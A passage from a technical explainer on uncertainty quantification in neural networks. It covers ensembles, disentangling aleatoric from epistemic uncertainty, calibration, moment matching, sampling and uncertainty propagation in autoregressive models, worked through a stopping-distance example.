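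A small ensemble also caps the estimate of model uncertainty. Knowing which of M equally weighted members is correct provides at most log₂ M bits, so five members can yield at most about 2.3 bits of model uncertainty, while the total entropy over 1,000 classes can reach almost 10 bits. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) studies which values a finite set of samples can produce and connects them to an odd finding by Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) that estimated model uncertainty can shrink as networks get larger, even when training data are scarce.

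### Errors that all the members share

Disagreement reveals only the errors that differ between members. Suppose cars at a certain speed always need 28 metres, and every member predicts 25. The members agree, so the estimated model uncertainty is zero. Many regression networks also output a variance, which is meant to represent outcome noise. Training fits it to the squared errors, and on average these are

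(true mean − prediction)² + variance of the outcome noise

In this case the sum is 9 + 0, so the network outputs a noise of 3 metres even though there is none. Kuhn and Heusinger-Heß likewise argue that such a variance output includes both kinds of uncertainty.

The shared error may come from misspecification, as when every member fits a straight line and the true function is a curve. *A High- and Variable-Dimensional Measurement of the Z+jets Differential Cross Section* (2026), a particle physics analysis, warns that an ensemble will not reveal that its members lack the capacity to fit the true function, and calls for separate cross-checks. A network that could represent the true function may still miss it, because data are limited and training usually penalises complicated functions. Jiménez and colleagues call this estimation bias. They trained an ensemble of ten networks on an artificial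 curve that oscillates rapidly on the left, where there is almost no noise, and is smooth on the right, where the noise is large. The networks smoothed over the oscillations, so on the left the ensemble reported too much noise and very little model uncertainty, when it should have reported little noise and high model uncertainty.

An ensemble can underestimate model uncertainty even without a shared bias. When all the members learn from the same data, their spread reflects only the random choices made during training. For example, a least-squares fit of y = θx reaches the same slope from any starting point, so ten fits to the same data show no spread, although the posterior standard deviation of θ may be 0.3.

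To measure what is missing, Jiménez and colleagues generated 20 data sets from the same artificial process and trained ten networks on each. The variance across all 200 networks is the average variance within a data set plus the variance between the data sets' averages, and the ensemble captured only the first part. The other methods they tested also systematically underestimated the full variance, and resampling the data for each ensemble member did not correct the underestimate. They recommend treating all such estimates as lower bounds.

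A Bayesian could reply that the posterior describes what one data set leaves unknown, so variation across data sets that nobody collected is the wrong standard. The two standards agree for the straight line, because the slope's variance is σ²/Σx² both in the posterior and across fresh data sets, so the ensemble of straight lines is wrong by either one. They may differ for neural networks, so an estimate below the 200-network variance is not necessarily a bad approximation of the posterior.

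Model uncertainty also depends on the prior and the architecture. With the two stops from 8 and 10 m/s, a designer who allows only straight lines gets no model uncertainty at 20 m/s. If she lets c vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, the uncertainty is 12 metres, and with 0.01 it is 1.2 metres. She cannot tell from the two stops which is right. In a large network, the same choice covers millions of parameters with no physical meaning, and Jiménez and colleagues call it "quite arbitrary".

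### Learning the uncertainty by minimising a loss

Running many networks takes a lot of compute, so some researchers train a single network to output its model uncertainty directly. For a yes-or-no question, the network outputs a distribution Q over the probability p of "yes", and a wide Q is supposed to indicate that the network has little evidence. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) shows why ordinary training does not produce a Q with this property.

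Their main example is a coin. A learner can find p itself by minimising a loss, because suitable losses are lowest on average at the true p. The natural extension is to average the loss over Q. With the squared loss and an outcome y of 0 or 1, the average is

(mean of Q − y)² + variance of Q

Any spread in Q adds to the loss, so the best Q has no spread, however many tosses the learner has seen. Bengs and colleagues prove this for all convex losses, including the logarithmic one. This happens because each toss shows only heads or tails, so the data provide no target for how uncertain the learner should be after N tosses.

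Practitioners therefore add a penalty, λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between Q and a uniform distribution. Bengs and colleagues prove that Q still has no spread if λ is too small, and never settles on the true p if λ is too large. In their simulation of 100,000 tosses of a fair coin, the entropy of Q was 0 bits with λ = 0.00001, 1.6 bits with λ = 0.1 and 4.9 bits with λ = 10, out of a maximum of about 10 bits.

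No single λ is right for every coin. If the penalty counts once for the whole sample, which matches the simulated figures, Q is roughly a bell curve with variance λ/(2N), whereas Bayes' rule gives p(1 − p)/N. The two agree if λ = 2p(1 − p), which is 0.5 for a fair coin and about 0.1 for one that lands heads 5 percent of the time, so the designer would have to know p to choose λ. The logarithmic loss with λ = 1 solves this for the coin because the best Q is then exactly the Bayesian posterior. But the networks in question apply the penalty to every training example, so its influence does not fade as the data grow.

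### Can experiments separate the two parts?

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, compared 19 methods on two collections of labelled photographs, ImageNet and the smaller CIFAR-10. The entropy split applies to twelve of the methods. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between its two parts was at least 0.78 for all twelve. A correlation of 1 would mean that both parts rank the images in the same order. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve.

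Some correlation is expected because ambiguous images are also relatively rare in ImageNet, so a model has less to learn from. The benchmark used disagreement among human labellers as a measure of the true outcome noise, and put the unavoidable correlation at no more than 0.45. That limit is uncertain because it relies on the methods' own estimates of model uncertainty. The benchmark also found a correlation of only 0.15 between the entropy of an ordinary network and a measure of how far an image lies from the training images. The distance measure had an advantage because it was tuned on the same kind of distorted images that later tested it, and it lost its lead when the distortion became stronger.

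de Jong and colleagues reject correlation as a test. If noisy images really are the ones a model knows least about, good estimates *should* correlate. They changed one source at a time instead. To vary model uncertainty, they trained on between 1 and 100 percent of the data. To vary outcome noise, they shuffled between 0 and 100 percent of the labels. Each estimate should follow the loss of accuracy in its own experiment and ignore it in the other. Their error score averages the four deviations from this ideal, so 0 is perfect.

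Across four data sets, the entropy split had average errors between 0.36 and 0.46, depending on the method that supplied the predictions. A split based on variances had larger errors, between 0.51 and 0.73. Each estimate generally followed the source of uncertainty it was meant to measure, but also responded to the other source. On CIFAR-10, the estimated noise rose as the training set grew, although the labels were no noisier. Wimmer and colleagues saw it fall in a similar earlier experiment. One possible reason for the difference is that de Jong and colleagues trained for more rounds on the smaller sets, which can make a network overconfident when it has few examples.

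On ImageNet, with an ensemble trained from scratch, the estimate of model uncertainty passed both tests. Its correlation with the effect of shuffled labels was only 0.015. The noise estimate failed because its correlation with the effect of data size was 0.947. Starting from a pretrained network made the separation much worse. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between estimated model uncertainty and the effect of label noise was 0.985 for a pretrained ensemble, compared with 0.312 for one trained from scratch. Mucsányi and colleagues used pretrained networks on ImageNet, which may explain part of their result.

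The shuffling test assumes that noisier labels leave model uncertainty unchanged, but in the formula σ²/Σx² the variance of the slope grows with the noise, so a perfect estimate of that variance would fail the test. The experiments also compare averages over whole data sets, so a good score does not show that the split is right for any single image.

*A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) avoids some of these problems by using 13 data sets for which the correct values are available. It reports less entanglement between the two parts than Mucsányi and colleagues did, but low entanglement did not guarantee accurate estimates. The estimates of model uncertainty followed the posterior variance fairly closely but tracked excess risk poorly. Excess risk is the additional loss that a model actually incurs on a given input because it has not learned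 the true relation, and it matters more for safety than the posterior variance does.

### Adjusting both parts together

Temperature scaling, a common remedy for overconfident predictions, divides a network's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. Applied to an ensemble's average prediction, it raises or lowers the total uncertainty everywhere. *JUCAL* uses two constants, c₁ and c₂. Dividing every member's scores by c₁ mainly adjusts the outcome noise, while multiplying each member's distance from the average score by c₂ adjusts the disagreement among members. The method uses the pair that gives the highest probability to the correct answers in a separate set of examples.

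Suppose two ensemble members give "yes" scores of 1 and 3 on a yes-or-no question. These scores correspond to probabilities of 73 and 95 percent, which average 84 percent. If c₁ is 1 and c₂ is 2, the scores become 0 and 4, and the average probability falls to 74 percent. If both members had a score of 2, c₂ would change nothing and the probability would stay at 88 percent. The ensemble can therefore become less confident where its members disagree without losing confidence where they agree.

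The main tests used language models with 17 to 770 million parameters on six text classification tasks, each with the full training data and with a tenth of it. *JUCAL* reduced the negative log-likelihood by up to 15 percent compared with the best existing calibration methods. It also reduced the number of candidate answers needed to include the right one in nearly all cases by up to 20 percent. On most of the data sets, ensembles of five models with this adjustment did better than ensembles of 50 with ordinary temperature scaling. For ensembles of 50, estimated model uncertainty was lower with the full data than with a tenth of it on all six tasks, while estimated outcome noise showed no consistent trend.

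That pattern is encouraging, but the fitting procedure uses only the averaged prediction, so it does not check the split directly. When all the members make the same mistake, c₂ cannot help because it multiplies a disagreement of zero.

### Variation between runs of the same model

With Monte Carlo dropout or a Bayesian network, a trained model can give different outputs for the same input because each prediction averages a limited number of random draws. If single runs vary with a standard deviation of 0.2, an average over 50 of them has a standard error of 0.2/√50, or about 0.03. More runs reduce this error, but they do not correct a poor approximation of the posterior. Even averaging over every possible set of dropped units would give dropout's approximation rather than the exact posterior prediction.

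Language model output is usually random by design. The model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and a decoding program draws one, appends it to the text and repeats. The operator can change the probabilities with a temperature setting. If the model gives "yes" 70 percent and "no" 30 percent, a temperature of 0.5 raises "yes" to 84 percent. How often an answer appears therefore depends on both the model and the temperature. Estimating that rate from repeated draws also introduces sampling error. If the true rate is 70 percent, the share observed in ten draws has a standard deviation of 14 percentage points.

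The operator can avoid the random draw by always taking the most probable token, but small numerical differences may remain. Computers round their results, so the order of additions can affect the sum. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A server may add numbers in a different order when it processes more requests at once. This rarely matters unless two tokens are almost equally probable. Then it can change which one is chosen, and every later token depends on that choice.

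Variation among repeated answers is also a popular measure of a language model's uncertainty. It cannot reveal an error that the model makes every time, because every answer comes from the same θ. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) also compares the model's answers with those of other models. On questions where a model's answers hardly varied, its wrong answers disagreed more with other models' answers than its correct ones did, on average. This held for all five reference models in the test. The difference was weaker on questions where the model's own answers varied.

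The paper treats variation within one model as aleatoric and disagreement between models as epistemic. But variation within one model can also be partly epistemic, as with the obscure question that has a single meaning. Comparing models has the same limit as comparing ensemble members, because models that learned the same error from similar text will agree on it.

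## How do input and model uncertainty combine in one prediction?

The speedometer leaves the car's true speed uncertain, and training leaves the slope θ uncertain. To combine the two, we can write the true speed as 10 + u and the slope as 2 + v. The errors u and v have means of zero and standard deviations of 1 and 0.3, as in the original example. The stopping distance is then

(2 + v)(10 + u) = 20 + 2u + 10v + uv

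The term 2u is the error due to speed, and its variance is 2² × 1², or 4. The term 10v is the error due to the slope, and its variance is 10² × 0.3², or 9. The last term, uv, is the interaction between the two errors. For example, a slope error of 0.3 adds 3 metres at 10 m/s but 3.3 metres at 11 m/s. The variance of uv is 1² × 0.3², or 0.09. If u and v are independent, the three terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to 13.09.

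The standard deviations do not add up in this way. Uncertainty about the speed alone gives a standard deviation of 2 metres, and uncertainty about the slope alone gives 3 metres. Together they give 3.6 metres rather than 5, because one error often offsets the other. A perfect speedometer would therefore reduce the standard deviation only from 3.6 to about 3 metres.

The table shows the chance that the car needs more than the 25 metres it has. The normal approximation treats the distance as normally distributed with the stated mean and variance. The values in the last column rely only on the assumption that speed and slope are normally distributed.

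| What is uncertain | Mean (m) | Variance (m²) | Chance of exceeding 25 m, normal approximation | Chance without the approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| speed only | 20 | 4 | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| slope only | 20 | 9 | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| both, independent | 20 | 13.09 | 8.3% | 8.8% |
| both, correlation 0.5 | 20.15 | 19.11 | 13.4% | 13.5% |

Calculating the chance from each source separately and adding the two gives 5.4 percent, well below the 8.8 percent for independent errors. The sum misses cases in which neither error is large enough by itself but the two together are, such as a speed of 11 m/s with a slope of 2.3. The normal approximation is also slightly too low because when both errors lengthen the distance, their interaction lengthens it further. This gives the true distribution a longer tail toward dangerously long distances.

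These figures assume that all speeds are equally common, so they centre the true speed on the displayed speed. On the residential street, where a displayed speed of 10 m/s implies a true speed of 9.6 ± 0.89 m/s, the normal approximation gives 4.4 percent. Outcome noise would add another term to the variance. If gravel and tyre temperature caused independent variation with a standard deviation of 1 metre, the variance in the third row would be 14.09.

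### Errors with a common cause

The errors in the last row of the table could be related if, for example, nobody knows whether the car has oversized tyres. Larger wheels turn more slowly at a given speed, so the speedometer reads too low. They also reduce the force that the brakes can apply to the road, so the car needs more distance to stop for each unit of speed, and the correct slope is higher.

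With a correlation of 0.5, the average of uv is 0.5 × 1 × 0.3, or 0.15, which moves the mean distance to 20.15 metres. The terms 2u and 10v now tend to have the same sign, which adds 2 × 2 × 10 × 0.15, or 6, to the variance. The interaction's variance rises slightly to 0.11, so the total variance is 19.11.

A shared cause can also make the errors offset each other, as when the same speedometer recorded the training speeds. With a correlation of −0.5, the variance falls to 7.11 and the chance of exceeding 25 metres to about 2.7 percent. That chance thus ranges from under 3 to over 13 percent depending on the correlation, even though the two standard deviations stay the same. Neither the speedometer's data sheet nor a posterior for θ alone contains the correlation, so the engineer has to look for shared causes.

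### How much of the total belongs to each source?

By the law of total variance, the variance of any quantity equals the variance of the group averages plus the average variance within the groups. For the car with independent errors, the law divides the same total variance in two ways.

If we group the possible distances by slope, the average distance for a given slope is 10θ, and these averages have a variance of 9. Within each group only the speed varies, and the average variance is 4.09. If we group by speed instead, the variance between groups is 4 and the average variance within them is 9.09. Both pairs add up to 13.09, but the 0.09 from the interaction is included in the input's share when we group by slope and in the model's share when we group by speed.

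The variance between groups is the expected reduction in variance from learning the grouping quantity first, so learning the exact speed would remove 4 on average and learning the exact slope would remove 9. The variance within groups also includes the interaction. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Deep Learning Classification with Noise in Discrete Inputs* (2023) describes a common way of estimating model uncertainty by subtracting the aleatoric part from the total. If the aleatoric part is input noise, this method counts the whole interaction as model uncertainty when it subtracts 4, and none of it when it subtracts 4.09.

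The interaction of 0.09 is small only because 10 and 2 are large compared with their uncertainties. Designers usually shift a network's inputs so that they average zero, and many of its weights are close to zero. If an input and the weight that multiplies it both have a mean of zero, the terms 2u and 10v disappear and the interaction is the entire variance. Grouping by the weight then attributes all of the variance to the input, and grouping by the input attributes all of it to the weight.

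When the sources are independent, we can avoid the choice by reporting the interaction separately. In the car example, the speed accounts for 31 percent of the variance, the slope for 69 percent and the interaction for 0.7 percent. Statisticians call these shares Sobol indices. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2017) notes that they are easy to interpret when the inputs are independent, because the decomposition is unique, but hard to estimate and interpret when the inputs are correlated.

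With a correlation of 0.5, learning the speed also provides information about the slope. On average, learning the speed would remove 12.3 of the 19.1 (64 percent), and learning the slope would remove 16.0 (84 percent). These shares add up to 148 percent.

Shapley effects give shares that add up to 100 percent. The method comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among cooperating players. Each source's share is the average of the uncertainty it removes when we learn it first and when we learn it last. The speed removes 12.3 if learned first and 3.1 if learned last, so its share is 7.7. The slope's share is 11.4. This is a reasonable convention, but it does not show why a share is large. The speed's share was 4.045 with independent errors, and we cannot tell from the new share how much of it comes from the correlation. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation*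 (2026) lists this as a limitation of the method, which cannot separate dependence from interaction.

### The first-order formula

The car's rule has one input and one parameter, so we can write out every term. For a neural network, engineers usually replace the function by its tangent at the best values of the inputs and parameters. Adams and Venturi (2026), in *Uncertainty propagation in auto-regressive random neural network models*, give the resulting formula when both are uncertain:

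Σ_y ≈ J_x Σ_x J_xᵀ + J_θ Σ_θ J_θᵀ + J_x Σ_xθ J_θᵀ + J_θ Σ_θx J_xᵀ

Σ_x and Σ_θ are the covariance matrices of the true inputs and the parameters. Each is a table of variances and covariances. Σ_xθ holds the covariances between inputs and parameters, and Σ_θx is its transpose, the same table with rows and columns swapped. A raised T also means transpose. J_x and J_θ are Jacobians, tables of slopes that give the change in each output per unit change in each input or parameter.

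For the car, each table contains a single number. J_x is 2, J_θ is 10, Σ_x is 1, Σ_θ is 0.09, and with a correlation of 0.5, Σ_xθ is 0.15. The formula gives a variance of 4 + 9 + 3 + 3 = 19. Because the tangent approximation has no uv term, the formula omits the 0.11 of variance from the interaction and leaves the mean at 20 instead of 20.15.

The formula covers only uncertainty from inputs and parameters. Adams and Venturi treat the output as fixed once both are known, so outcome noise must be added separately. They also take the parameter distribution as given. In their experiments, they estimated its width from how much the parameters still moved late in training, then multiplied the standard deviations by 5 or 100 to make the effect large enough to study. The experiments therefore test how uncertainty is propagated but do not show how large model uncertainty is in practice. The covariance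 terms between inputs and parameters become especially important when a network's output serves as its next input.

Because the formula uses slopes, a model can make a correct prediction and still give the wrong value for the uncertainty that comes from the input. Suppose the true distance is 0.2 times the square of the speed. At 10 m/s that is 20 metres, which the rule y = 2x also predicts, so a test at exactly that speed would not reveal the rule's error. But the true slope there is 4 instead of 2, so the speedometer contributes a variance of about 16 instead of 4. The chance that the speed error alone pushes the distance above 25 metres is 12 percent instead of 0.6 percent.

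### Where the tangent fails

Many networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose the input has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The output is zero half the time, and its mean is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. The mean of the squared output is 0.5. Subtracting the squared mean, about 0.16, gives a variance of about 0.34.

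The tangent cannot give either number. Just above zero, the function has a slope of 1, so the formula gives a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Just below zero, the slope is 0, so the formula gives a variance of 0. A tiny change in the best estimate of the input can therefore change the stated variance from three times the correct value to zero.

Adams and Venturi use a variant of ReLU that keeps a small slope for negative inputs. They note that the tangent is exact if an input error does not push any unit across its kink, and that it can remain fairly accurate for larger errors. Their abstract makes the same claim for parameter errors, but this is too strong when inputs and parameters both vary, because even for y = θx, which has no kinks, the tangent omits the product of the two errors, uv.

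Approximating a network by its tangent at the mean input can produce an unlimited error in the output variance. *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks* (Kuang and Lin, 2026) gives the example of a network that computes the sine of a normal input with mean zero. The variance of the tangent's output equals the input variance, which can grow without limit, while the variance of the sine never exceeds one half.

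### Sampling and nested sampling

Random sampling accounts for kinks in the function. After 1,000 paired draws of a speed and a slope, the estimate of the 8.8 percent chance has a standard error of 0.9 percentage points. Halving that error takes four times as many draws, however many inputs and parameters the model has.

Paired draws like these are enough to estimate the total uncertainty. To divide it into parts, the program usually nests the draws. For each of N sampled speeds, it tries M slopes and averages the results, which takes N × M runs of the model. Each average still contains some noise from its slopes, and this noise inflates the variance between the averages. If each speed gets five new slopes, that variance is 4 + 9.09/5, or 5.8, instead of 4. With 20 slopes per speed, it is still 4.5. Sampling more speeds does not correct this, because it does not reduce the noise in each average.

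*On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators* (2017) shows that whenever a program applies a curved function, such as a square or a logarithm, to an average from a finite inner sample, a bias can remain however large the outer sample is. According to *Nested Multilevel Monte Carlo with Preintegration for Efficient Risk Estimation* (2026), the leading part of the bias shrinks as 1/M, where M is the inner sample size. Both samples therefore have to grow. By the general bound in *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators*, the mean squared error falls only as the inverse square root of the total number of runs, so reducing it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many runs, compared with ten times as many for ordinary sampling. The error can fall faster when the function is smooth.

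Using the same slopes for every speed nearly removes the bias. With five shared slopes, the expected variance between averages is 4.02. An ensemble works this way, because each of its networks processes every sampled input. But sharing slopes makes the total less accurate for the same number of runs. Combining 50 speeds with 20 shared slopes gives 1,000 runs, but because these include only 20 different slopes, the mean distance has a standard error of 0.73 metres, compared with 0.11 metres for 1,000 paired draws.

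### Moment matching

Moment matching passes a mean and a variance through the network instead of a single value, which avoids random draws. *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks* (2024) describes a layer-by-layer calculation. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results, then applies a function such as ReLU. The method computes the mean and variance after each step and uses them for the next.

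For the multiplication, Wieczorek, de Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning*, give a rule that allows both the weights and the inputs to be uncertain. For one weight W and one input x, without an added constant, the variance of the product is

(σ_W² + μ_W²) σ_x² + σ_W² μ_x²

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each. With the car's numbers, this is 4.09 + 9, or 13.09, so the rule includes the interaction that the tangent misses. It also assumes that the weight and the input are independent, so it cannot produce the 19.11.

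The next table compares several methods on the single ReLU with a standard normal input. The unscented transform evaluates the function at a few chosen points and takes a weighted average of the results. Here the points are 0, with a weight of two thirds, and ±1.73, with a weight of one sixth each.

| Method | Cost | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| exact answer | | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| tangent just above the kink | 1 run and a slope | 0 | 1 |
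| tangent just below the kink | 1 run and a slope | 0 | 0 |
| unscented transform | 3 runs | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| random sampling | 100 runs | 0.40 ± 0.06 | 0.34 ± 0.07 |
| moment matching | 1 formula | 0.40 | 0.34 |

Moment matching works best for a single unit with a normal input. After the first ReLU, the values are no longer normally distributed, but the method treats them as if they were. *Uncertainty propagation through trained multi-layer perceptrons* (2026) derives exact means and variances for networks with one hidden layer and notes that the normality assumption is an approximation at every later layer.

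Kuang and Lin derive exact formulas for a single layer with ReLU and several other activation functions, including the covariances between units. For smooth functions, they prove that the error of moment matching shrinks with the fourth power of the input's standard deviation, so halving the standard deviation divides the error by 16. The error of the tangent approximation generally shrinks with the square, or by a factor of 4. The proof does not cover ReLU, which has no derivative at zero.

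They also tested the methods on one random network from each of 36 families, with three levels of input uncertainty. They measured each method's error as its Kullback–Leibler divergence from a bell curve with the correct mean and variance. At the highest level of uncertainty, the tangent's error was a median of 340 times that of moment matching, and the errors of two versions of the unscented transform were a median of 33 and 2,000 times that of moment matching. At the lowest level, moment matching had a smaller error than the tangent in all 32 cases where the tangent gave a finite result.

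The paper gives an example where its method fails. A hidden unit outputs 0 or 2 with equal probability, and the next unit switches on only if it receives more than 3, so it never switches on. But a bell curve with the hidden unit's mean and variance, both 1, exceeds 3 about 2.3 percent of the time. The resulting error in the prediction grows with the weight on the second unit's output, so it can be any size. This kind of error is likely wherever a system switches between two modes, because the mean of the two modes may be a value that never occurs.

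Large networks need further approximations. Storing every covariance in a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, would take roughly a thousand to a hundred thousand times as much memory as an ordinary run, so Wieczorek and colleagues keep only the variances. Kuang and Lin show that ignoring covariances can severely understate uncertainty. If m hidden units all copy the same input and the output is their average, the output equals the input, but a method that treats the copies as independent divides the variance by m. With 100 units that all copy the speedometer, it would give a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s instead of 1 m/s.

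Wieczorek and colleagues partly correct such errors by multiplying the variances at key layers by constants fitted on separate data. Their method takes two to three times as long as one ordinary run. They tested how well a network using it could select which images to classify. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, the network could classify 45.1 percent of the images while keeping the error rate on those images to 0.5 percent. Four random draws of the weights gave 44.9 percent but required more computation. An earlier method based on tangents gave 36.7 percent, slightly less than a network that did not account for the uncertainty. The researchers explain that tangents leave the average prediction unchanged inside the network, so they add little information about which answers to withhold. Only the weights were uncertain in these tests, so they do not show how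 well the method would work if the inputs were noisy too.

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) track means, variances and further numbers that describe how the values depart from a bell curve. For networks with random weights and n units per layer, they prove that the best version of their method reaches a given small error in about 1/n of the time that sampling needs. In tests with 256 units per layer, it was sometimes more than 100 times as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation. Their networks had fixed, untrained weights and normally distributed inputs. The proof does not account for the structure that training introduces among the weights, so the advantage may not carry over to a trained network.

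### Where does extra input noise appear?

In the 2024 experiment by Valdenegro-Toro and colleagues, the tangent barely raised the reported input uncertainty, and the model uncertainty grew instead. Their main test used the two-moons data set, in which a network separates two interlocking crescents of points. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 in the training points and 0.25, 0.5 or 1.0 in the test points. They used a small network with ReLU units in five versions: a plain one, an ensemble of five, and three that vary the network at random over 20 runs. They saw similar behaviour in all five versions, and also when the task was to predict a number instead of a class.

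The paper describes this as input noise becoming epistemic, but its definitions suggest a simpler explanation, which it does not give. The program lists means and variances, then reports the variance of the means as the input part and the average of the variances as the model part. With random sampling, each entry in the list belongs to one sampled input, and its variance describes the disagreement among models. With the tangent, each entry appears to belong to one *model*, and its variance is the input noise carried through the tangent. The program would then report model disagreement as the input part and input noise as the model part.

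We can check this explanation on the car by doubling the speedometer's error.

| Method and reported part | Speed error 1 m/s | Speed error 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| sampling, "input" | 4 | 16 |
| sampling, "model" | 9.09 | 9.36 |
| tangent, "input" | 9 | 9 |
| tangent, "model" | 4.09 | 16.36 |

The tangent's "input" part stays at 9 and its "model" part quadruples, much like the pattern in the experiment. Both methods give the same total, 13.09 in the first column and 25.36 in the second. If the explanation is right, the labels were exchanged in the experiment but the nature of the noise did not change.

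The tangent always leaves the average prediction at the network's output for the recorded point, so no amount of input noise can blur the boundary between the two classes. The paper also counts this clear boundary as an advantage over sampling, which blurred it. But in the usual version of this data set, each crescent has a radius of 1. When the noise is that large, many points could belong to either class, and a prediction close to 50 percent is correct for them. Some of the raggedness under sampling may still come from using too few draws. The tangent takes much less computation, since it needs M runs instead of N × M.

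In *Disentangling Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, Ramirez, Alcibar and colleagues (2026) predicted the oil temperature inside an electrical transformer at a floating solar plant in Spain. They used a physics-informed network, which is penalised during training for violating a physical equation, in this case the equation for how heat spreads. The network outputs a mean and a variance for each position and time. The researchers used the average variance output as the measure of outcome noise, and the variation of the mean across sampled parameters as the measure of model uncertainty.

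When Ramirez and colleagues added noise of 2, 4 and 6 percent to the temperature and load measurements, the outcome noise rose steadily and the model uncertainty stayed about the same. The network's inputs are position and time, which remained exact. The measurements enter through the training loss, so their noise ends up in the variance output. They see the stable model uncertainty as evidence that the method separates the two sources well. But noisier data should leave parameters less certain, as in the formula σ²/Σx² for the slope of the stopping-distance rule, so an estimate of model uncertainty that does not respond to the noise may be too low.

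Valdenegro-Toro and colleagues raised the noise after training, when a learned variance can no longer adapt, whereas Ramirez and colleagues raised it in the training data. An engineer who trains on noisy readings and then propagates the same noise would count it twice, unless she also treats the true input as unknown during training, as Martin and Elster do.

The labels can lead to bad decisions. Suppose the speedometer's error is 2 m/s and the engineer can afford either a better sensor or more test stops. Under the tangent's labels, 16.36 of the total variance of 25.36 is "model", which suggests more test stops. She can instead reduce each error in the calculation and compare the totals. Halving the error in θ lowers the variance to 18.34, and halving the speedometer's error lowers it to 13.09, so she should buy the sensor.

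## What happens when one prediction becomes the next input?

A weather program computes tomorrow's weather from today's, then uses that forecast as the input for predicting the day after. Only the first step starts from measurements. After that, the total uncertainty of each prediction becomes the input uncertainty of the next. The same parameters θ produce every prediction, so an error in θ has already affected the later inputs.

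The rule x(t+1) = θx(t) shows how much the dependence between the input and θ matters. Let x(0) be exactly 1, and let θ have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. After T steps, x(T) = θ^T. If we write θ as 1 + v, this is 1 + Tv to first order, so its variance is 0.01T². Treating the input at each step as unrelated to θ amounts to drawing a new θ every time. To first order, the result is then 1 plus the sum of T independent errors, with a variance of only 0.01T. This variance is too small because independent errors partly cancel, while an error in a single θ pushes x in the same direction at every step. After ten steps, the correct first-order standard deviation is 1.0, but the independence assumption gives 0.32.

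Even the first-order figure is too low. Ten steps with θ = 1.1 give 2.59, while ten steps with θ = 0.9 give 0.35, so upward errors grow faster than downward errors. If θ is normally distributed, the exact mean and standard deviation of x(10) are 1.52 and 1.67.

The double integral for the predictive distribution multiplies the distributions of the true input and θ, which assumes that the two are independent. Feeding a model's prediction back in as its next input breaks that assumption after one step, even if it held at the start.

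### Keeping track of the correlation

Adams and Venturi handle this by applying their one-step formula again at every step. The covariance of the current state, Σ_t, takes the place of Σ_x, and the covariance between the state and the parameters, C_t, takes the place of Σ_xθ. A second formula updates C_t:

C_{t+1} = J_x C_t + J_θ Σ_θ

In the example, both slopes are 1 at the mean, so C grows by 0.01 per step. The first step adds 0.01 to the variance, the second adds 0.03 and the tenth adds 0.19, for a total of 1.00 over the ten steps. With C fixed at zero, every step would add 0.01.

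The covariance C is also useful when a new measurement arrives. If an exact sensor shows x(5) = 1.5, then θ must be about 1.08. A program that tracks C can correct its estimate of θ along with the state. Otherwise it corrects only the state, and its next forecast starts to drift again.

Adams and Venturi tested these updates on Lorenz-63, a chaotic system of three equations from a simplified model of convection in air. A small difference between two starting points grows about a hundredfold in 5.1 time units, which they take as the limit of predictability. They trained a neural network with about 9,000 parameters to advance the system by 0.01 time units, then applied it repeatedly. When they described the state by a single bell curve, the predicted variance was soon too large, and it became unstable at around time 2, after about 200 steps. The likely reason is that paths in this system separate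 quickly but stay within a bounded region. The tangent approximation captures the separation but not the bound, so its variance keeps growing.

The remedy is to replace the single bell curve with a cloud of points called particles. Each particle starts as an exact state drawn from the initial distribution. The network moves it forward with the parameters at their mean values, while the two update formulas build up a small bell curve around it to represent the uncertainty in θ. After a set number of steps, the program draws one random state from each bell curve, moves the particle there and resets its covariances to zero. The cloud can take any shape, and each tangent only has to be accurate near its own particle.

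If the program goes too many steps between resets, the small bell curves spread beyond the range where the tangents are accurate, and the calculation becomes unstable again. Resetting too often makes it understate the uncertainty, because it keeps discarding the covariance between state and parameters before that covariance has much effect. For the rule x(t+1) = θx(t), resetting every m steps gives a first-order variance of 0.01mT after T steps. After ten steps, the standard deviation is 0.32 if the program resets every step and 0.71 if it resets every five, compared with the correct 1.0.

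By that calculation, any reset during the forecast loses some variance. The loss was small for Lorenz-63, perhaps because a wrong parameter pushes a chaotic state in different directions at different times, so errors at distant steps are less alike. Up to the limit of predictability, the mean and spread with 1,000 particles and a reset every 20 steps closely matched those from 3,000 ordinary random runs of the network. Reset intervals from 10 to 50 steps worked about equally well, and 100 particles gave comparable results.

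Adams and Venturi also tried drawing many states from every bell curve and keeping a random selection. A particle disappears if none of its draws are kept. With ten particles and ten draws from each, a given particle has a 33 percent chance of disappearing at each reset, and this chance approaches 37 percent as both numbers grow. When the resets were frequent, the cloud of particles gradually collapsed.

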